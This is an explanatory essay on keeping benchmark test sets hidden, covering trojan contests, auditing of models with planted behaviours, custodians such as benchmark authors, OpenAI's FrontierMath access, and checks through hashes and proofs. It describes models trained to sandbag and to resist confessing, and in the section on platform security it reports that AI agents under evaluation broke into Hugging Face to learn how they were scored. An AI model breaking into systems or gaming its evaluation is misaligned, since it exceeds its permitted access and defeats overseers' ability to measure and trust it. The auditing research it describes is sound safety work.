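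Many trojan contests avoid the difficulty by having entrants determine only whether a model has a trojan, a question with a single correct answer. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists 27 rounds of the US government's TrojAI contest between 2020 and 2024, which covered detecting trojans and reducing their effects. The paper's 2025 contest, held with the European Space Agency, returned to the harder task of identifying the triggers, this time in models that forecast time series.

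### A secret that works only once

A withheld set of prompts can test many circuits, but a hidden explanation is no longer a useful test once someone publishes it. Casper and colleagues revealed their four triggers after the contest, so anyone can now name them without studying the network. Organisers can't prevent this by keeping the solution secret, because a team that gets full marks knows its answer is right and can publish it.

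Taylor and colleagues could use the same five models in both phases of their main game because they didn't tell the searching team its first results. If the team had learned the answers, the same people couldn't have played again. AI agents make repetition easier because each run can start with no memory of the last. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

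This works only while the agents don't know the possible answers, but Sheshadri and colleagues published their list of 14 behaviours. An agent that had seen the list could guess ten of them without examining the model and be right 10/14 = 71% of the time, well above the 58% achieved with the best tool. Later agents may learn the list from their training data. Organisers who want a lasting test therefore need a supply of new models with new planted behaviours, which takes much more work than writing new prompts for the names task.

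### Planted mechanisms may be easier to find

Success on planted mechanisms may not carry over to those a model learns in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, citing *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which found that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of its internal representations. A behaviour that develops gradually during general training could be spread more widely. A related difficulty is that Casper's transformer learned to imitate a planted function without learning the function's steps.

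A planted behaviour can also be harder to find than a natural one, because its makers can disguise it. Taylor and colleagues note that their planting team trained the models directly to sandbag, so the models could do it without reasoning about it in text an auditor could read. A model that started sandbagging by accident might be easier to catch.

How a behaviour is planted also greatly affects success rates. In AuditBench, the agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which training method best matches the difficulty of auditing future models.

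## Who can be trusted to hold the secret

A hidden test needs a custodian, the person or body that holds the withheld data or answers and runs the scoring. Drawing new test cases after the deadline shortens the time for which anyone has to keep a secret, but someone still has to draw the cases fairly and score the entries. Entrants have to trust the custodian to do several separate things:

- keep the data from leaking, deliberately or by accident
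- stay out of the contest, or at least gain no advantage from having seen the data
- calculate the scores correctly
- give every entrant the same rules, information and number of attempts
- keep the server running for as long as researchers rely on the benchmark

A custodian can do well on some of these and badly on others. A professor who guards a test set carefully may still enter the contest, or change jobs and stop maintaining the server.

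### Benchmark authors who also enter

The researchers who made MIB also run its private test, as is common for academic benchmarks. They understand the data and the scoring code, so they can fix faults quickly, and they don't need to pay anyone or sign a contract. But they also develop their own methods.

Two organisers of the 2025 contest also entered it. BlackboxNLP (2025) lists Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov among the workshop's seven organisers, and they are the first two authors of the report on the results. Both also co-wrote *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), which describes the entry that combined resampling with integer linear programming, and Arad is one of three authors credited with equal contributions to that paper. In their report, Arad and colleagues single out this entry for its strong CMD scores, although it never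 beat the best baseline by more than 0.01.

Neither paper mentions the overlap or describes any step to separate the two roles, and BlackboxNLP's call for entries has no rule about organisers taking part. The organisers may have had an unwritten arrangement. They didn't hide the overlap, since both author lists are public. Nikankin and colleagues describe choosing their settings on MIB's public validation sets, as the contest intended, and there is no evidence that anyone used the private prompts to develop the entry.

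Rules about overlap are still useful because readers can't check for themselves whether it influenced an entry. Someone who has read a private test set knows what kind of sentence it contains and may unintentionally prefer a design that suits it. Contests can also involve judgment. BlackboxNLP planned for the workshop organisers and MIB's creators to assess entries on novelty as well as effectiveness, and four of this entry's seven authors had helped create MIB. The report on the results named no overall winner.

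Such overlap would be hard to avoid in a field this small, where people who know enough to design a good test of interpretability methods have usually learned it by building them. Four teams took part, but two of them shared eight of their nine members, so the entries came from roughly three research groups. Excluding the organisers' group would have left two. The strongest baselines also came from MIB's own authors. Hanna and Belinkov helped develop the EAP-IG method for finding circuits, and Geiger helped develop DAS.

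### Rules for organisers who compete

Research on language processing has a long history of such contests, known there as shared tasks. Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks*, raised the question of organisers who enter their own. Nissim and colleagues, in *Sharing Is Caring*, then collected results from many shared tasks and gave each team a normalised rank:

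(rank − 1) / (number of teams − 1)

Normalised rank runs from 0 for first place to 1 for last, so the average over all teams is about 0.5. The 56 teams that included an organiser averaged 0.08, compared with 0.52 for the 732 teams with no members from companies. The tasks that organisers entered had only 3.5 teams on average. In a contest of four teams, second place scores 1/3, so a team would average 0.08 if it finished first about three times in four and second the rest of the time.

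This doesn't show that organisers misused their access. They have often worked on the problem longer than anyone else, and they may enter only when they have a good system. But readers can't tell whether skill or access produced the results, which is a reason to have a rule even if everybody behaves well.

Existing rules on organisers' conflicts of interest vary in strictness. DCASE, which runs contests on recognising sounds, tells organisers in its *Rules* not to enter their own tasks. Other researchers from the same institute may enter if a clear arrangement prevents them from gaining an unfair advantage, and they must document that arrangement in their technical report. DISRPT, a contest on analysing the structure of texts, lets organisers enter but marks their results and requires a footnote declaring the overlap between organisers and entrants. ISCA, an association for speech research,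 tells organisers to disclose conflicts of interest and pass the affected decisions to neutral colleagues.

DCASE's rule would have excluded Arad and Belinkov from the MIB contest, though not necessarily their five co-authors. DISRPT's rule seems better for a contest with four teams, since it needs no extra resources and keeps every entry. MIB could also have someone who isn't competing write the private prompts and run the scoring.

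### FrontierMath and OpenAI

AI companies have the engineers and computing power that academic custodians often lack. They also build the models that many benchmarks test, so a company that holds a test set may have a strong interest in the results.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and most of their solutions. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else.

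Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model, which set a record on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians didn't know who was paying for the problems they had written. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have told them more.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that there was only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on a holdout set, which was still in preparation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

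The holdout was meant to be 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would never receive. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported that OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 unpublished problems in the three easier tiers, leaving 53 held out. In the hardest tier, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions and had never seen the other 20.

Epoch AI could now compare a model's scores on the two groups:

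| GPT-5.4 Pro's score | Solutions available to OpenAI | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. In Tier 4 the model solved 11 of the 20 problems OpenAI hadn't seen and 7 of the 28 that OpenAI had seen. If access made no difference, a split at least this unlikely would occur about 7% of the time.

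These results give no sign that access helped, but they can't rule out a moderate benefit. In the easier tiers, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 15 points, so access could have raised the score by as much as 25 points or not at all. A holdout meant to check one entrant needs many more than 53 problems to detect an advantage of a few points.

The case also shows that a custodian can treat entrants unequally without leaking anything. OpenAI's contract gave it access that its competitors had no equivalent to. Chatbot Arena's unequal private testing raised a similar concern, and in both cases the public learned about the arrangement late.

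MIB couldn't use the same kind of holdout, because its answers are obvious from the prompts. A custodian would have to withhold the prompts themselves to protect the test from one entrant.

### Semi-private data in the ARC Prize

A custodian can also lose control of test data by using them. To test a commercial language model, organisers usually have to send the questions to the company's computers through an application programming interface (API). The company then has the questions, whatever it has promised to do with them.

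The ARC Prize, a contest on abstract visual puzzles, keeps two hidden test sets of 120 tasks each, which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARC Prize 2025*. The "semi-private" set provides the leaderboard scores during the contest. The organisers have never published its tasks, but they have sent them to commercial APIs and accept that some may have leaked. The fully private set decides the final results, though Chollet and colleagues call even this set only "theoretically free from leakage".

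The 2025 contest received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams on Kaggle. Entrants submitted programs that were run on the private tasks, so the organisers could use the fully private set without sending it to entrants. They can't use that set to test a model that a company won't hand over.

MIB doesn't have this problem because anyone can download its four models, so the maintainers can run the private prompts on their own machines. The problem would arise if an interpretability benchmark allowed methods that ask a commercial model to read prompts and explain a network's behaviour. The organisers would then need something like the ARC Prize's two sets and would have to tell readers which set produced each score.

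### Contest platforms

A platform such as AIcrowd or Codabench usually doesn't compete in the contests it hosts and applies the same software to everybody, so entrants don't have to trust a rival. But the organisation they have to trust runs many contests at once and may know little about the data.

Platforms make mistakes in scoring. After one 2025 contest, AIcrowd withdrew the winners it had announced for one track because it had compiled the results incorrectly. In *An update on Task 1 API Track Winners*, AIcrowd apologised and said it had reviewed and corrected all the submissions, but it didn't explain what had gone wrong. The top two teams in the new ranking scored 0.575 and 0.572, so even a small error could have changed the winner.

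Such errors are hard for outsiders to find when the data are hidden, because they can't repeat the calculation. The baseline scores in Arad and colleagues' report probably come from the public test, but readers can tell this only because Mueller and colleagues had already published the same numbers.

Platforms can also close. CodaLab, which hosted the two Trojan Detection Challenges, ran contests for 13 years and processed millions of submissions, according to its successor, Codabench. It stopped accepting new contests in September 2025 and warned users that it would disable submissions at the end of the year. All processing stopped on 20 January 2026, as Letournel (2026) announced in *Migration from Codalab to Codabench production server*. Organisers could move their contests to Codabench, but if those of an old contest had lost interest or lost the data, its hidden test set became useless.

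The BEA 2019 Shared Task, a contest on correcting grammatical errors, had already been through one such move. When CodaLab retired its older servers, the organisers transferred the test to a newer one. They couldn't transfer the past submissions, but they hoped people would keep using the test set for years. The newer server stopped processing submissions in January 2026, so the test would have to be moved again to stay in use.

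Security is another reason not to rely entirely on a platform. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to learn how they were scored. MIB's leaderboard is on Hugging Face, but nothing indicates that the agents touched its data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications.

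### Independent evaluators and public bodies

An independent evaluator tests other people's systems and has none of its own to promote. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators need money and access, and both may come from the companies they test. Epoch AI, for example, had no model in the FrontierMath rankings, but its contract with its funder caused it difficulties.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in audits in older industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Participants at a 2026 workshop on verifying AI development were also concerned that evaluators often have few resources and see little of how companies develop their models, according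 to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

These limits matter less for MIB, because an evaluator wouldn't need any company's cooperation to run circuits in models that are already public. It would need a computer, the private prompts and someone who understands the scoring code. But the work brings little money or recognition, so an evaluator with more urgent tasks may not want it.

A public body could provide more stability. The US standards agency, NIST, runs its own contests, and its *GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan* includes a separate test set and rules for submitting packaged programs. The US government also ran its TrojAI contest for years. Public bodies have little reason to favour one research group over another. But they can lose their funding when political priorities change, and they may not take up a test as specialised as MIB while only a few groups use it.

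| Custodian | Usually strong on | Usually weak on |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark authors | Understanding the data and the scorer | Competing entries, continuity |
| Contest platforms | Equal treatment, no entry of their own | Errors in unfamiliar data, closures |
| AI companies | Money and computing power | Competing entries, equal treatment |
| Independent evaluators | No method or model to promote | Funding, dependence on companies |
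| Public bodies | Equal treatment, larger budgets | Political priorities, interest in small fields |

For a benchmark of MIB's size, the authors are probably the only people currently willing to do the work. Mueller and colleagues call MIB a "living benchmark" and intend to keep supporting it. Their acknowledgments list 11 funding sources, but several are doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships, which usually last only a few years. A second institution with a copy of the private prompts and the scoring code could take over if the first stopped.

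### What a published hash can show

Some technical methods let entrants check part of a custodian's work. The simplest is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash.

MIB's maintainers could publish a hash of the private test file now and release the file when they retire the prompts. Anyone could then hash the file and compare. If the two hashes matched, the maintainers hadn't changed the prompts or answers since publishing the first hash. If the maintainers had also kept the uploaded circuits, anyone could rerun the scorer on them and check every score on the leaderboard.

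The maintainers would have to avoid giving away the data in the process. If they published a separate hash for each private addition, an attacker with a laptop could hash all 100 million possible examples in minutes and find the whole private set by matching the hashes. Adding a long random number to each example before hashing it prevents this, because the attacker would have to guess the number too. The maintainers would keep these numbers secret and release them with the prompts.

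If the maintainers hashed each prompt separately, they could also show an auditor a few prompts and prove that those belonged to the test, without revealing the rest. But a hash can't prove that the prompts have stayed secret, because it would still match if someone had leaked them.

### Secure hardware and proofs

With a hash, entrants also have to wait until the prompts are retired before they can check a score. To check it immediately, they need evidence about how it was calculated.

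Some modern processors can run a program in protected memory and produce a signed statement identifying the program, a process called attestation. An entrant could use it to confirm that the published version of MIB's scorer had run on a file with the published hash, without seeing the file. According to FAR.AI's account of the workshop, the main limitations are that users have to trust the manufacturer and its handling of cryptographic keys, and that current designs offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine. These designs also work poorly with the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Size would be less of an obstacle for MIB, whose largest model has 8 billion parameters, or about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

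A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of special hardware to show that a calculation gave a particular result without revealing the private inputs. MIB could publish a score with a proof that it came from running the public scorer on the uploaded circuit and the file that matches the published hash. The proof has to refer to the hash, because otherwise the custodian could run the correct calculation on different prompts.

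The drawback is that producing a proof for a language model's output has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than producing the output, although researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years. Scoring a single circuit entry for the names task means running nine circuits on a thousand prompts, which is 9,000 model runs, not counting the counterfactual ones. If each proof took a thousand times as long as a run, proving one score would take as long as nine million runs.

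A second custodian could repeat the calculation, which would take far less computation than a proof. Small differences between the two results would be normal, since graphics processors can get slightly different totals by adding the same numbers in a different order, but an error like AIcrowd's would probably be obvious. Entrants would have to trust that the two custodians weren't both mistaken or working together, and the second copy of the data could also leak.

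### Splitting the data between holders

Two custodians could instead hold half the prompts each, run the scorer on their own half and publish both results. Suppose each custodian has a 2% chance of leaking its data in a given year, and the risks are independent. Compared with giving one such custodian the whole set, splitting it raises the chance that some prompts leak from 2% to about 4%, but lowers the chance that all of them leak from 2% to 0.04%.

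Splitting also makes a leak easier to notice. If the halves come from the same population, a method that wasn't fitted to either half should score about the same on both. For a featurizer with 90% accuracy and 500 private examples in each half, the margin of error on the difference is a little under 4 percentage points. A gap of 10 points would suggest that someone had fitted the method to one half. The comparison couldn't reliably detect a smaller advantage, such as two points, because it would fall within the margin of error.

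Splitting the hidden prompts between institutions would also help when organisers want to compete. If the Technion group held half of MIB's prompts and another university held the rest, each could still enter the contest, and readers could judge its entry by the half it had never seen. With four or five participating groups, this may be more realistic than finding a custodian with no connection to the field. The 50 multiple-choice questions are too few to split.

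None of these methods can show that the custodian chose a good test. A hash, an attested program and a mathematical proof would all work just as well on prompts with wrong answers, or on prompts that happened to favour one kind of circuit.

### The case for publishing everything

The main argument for full openness is that outsiders can't find mistakes in a test they can't see, and a mistake in the answers affects every score the server returns.

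FrontierMath's later history supports this argument. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total was higher after human reviewers checked them. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the new version addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. If every error had made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version.

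The benchmark had by then been in use for a year and a half, and expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems. Outsiders could see only 12 of them. If the full set had been public, mathematicians and AI developers who disagreed with an answer could have reported it, and many of the errors would probably have been found sooner. But publication would also have put the answers into the training data of later models, which is why Epoch AI kept them private.

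The errors made the scores a less reliable measure of how much advanced mathematics a model can do, but they did less damage to comparisons between models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections but that models ranked in a similar order. A wrong answer in the key usually makes every good model lose the same point.

MIB's prompts are much simpler, so wrong answers are less likely, but an error in a generator can still affect many examples at once. If the counterfactual version of one private template for the names task had a mistake, the scorer would patch in the wrong activations for every prompt built from that template, and entrants would see only a slightly lower score. If the mistake were in the public data, a researcher looking at a few examples might notice it within minutes.

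Openness also removes the need for a custodian, which avoids the problems of competing organisers, closed servers and unequal access. Researchers can examine the individual prompts on which a method fails, and they usually learn more from these than from an average. Other people can also repeat the measurements, as is normal in science and as an outside team did with SAEBench.

An independent audit answers part of the objection. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can find a common fault without reading all the private prompts. If 5% of them contain errors, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty prompt. Rare faults need larger samples, but an auditor could read all 50 multiple-choice questions in an afternoon. Epoch AI's review shows that AI systems can now do much of the checking, even for research-level mathematics. But Epoch AI was auditing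 its own benchmark, so outsiders had to trust its account of the results.

Releasing a hidden test set once it is retired is a more complete answer, because everyone can then check the old scores while a new hidden set takes over. The release comes too late for anyone who has already relied on a faulty score, so a hidden set shouldn't stay in use for many years. For MIB's arithmetic and names tasks, replacing the prompts every year or two would take fairly little work. Releasing the first set would also let anyone check the baseline scores from the 2025 contest.
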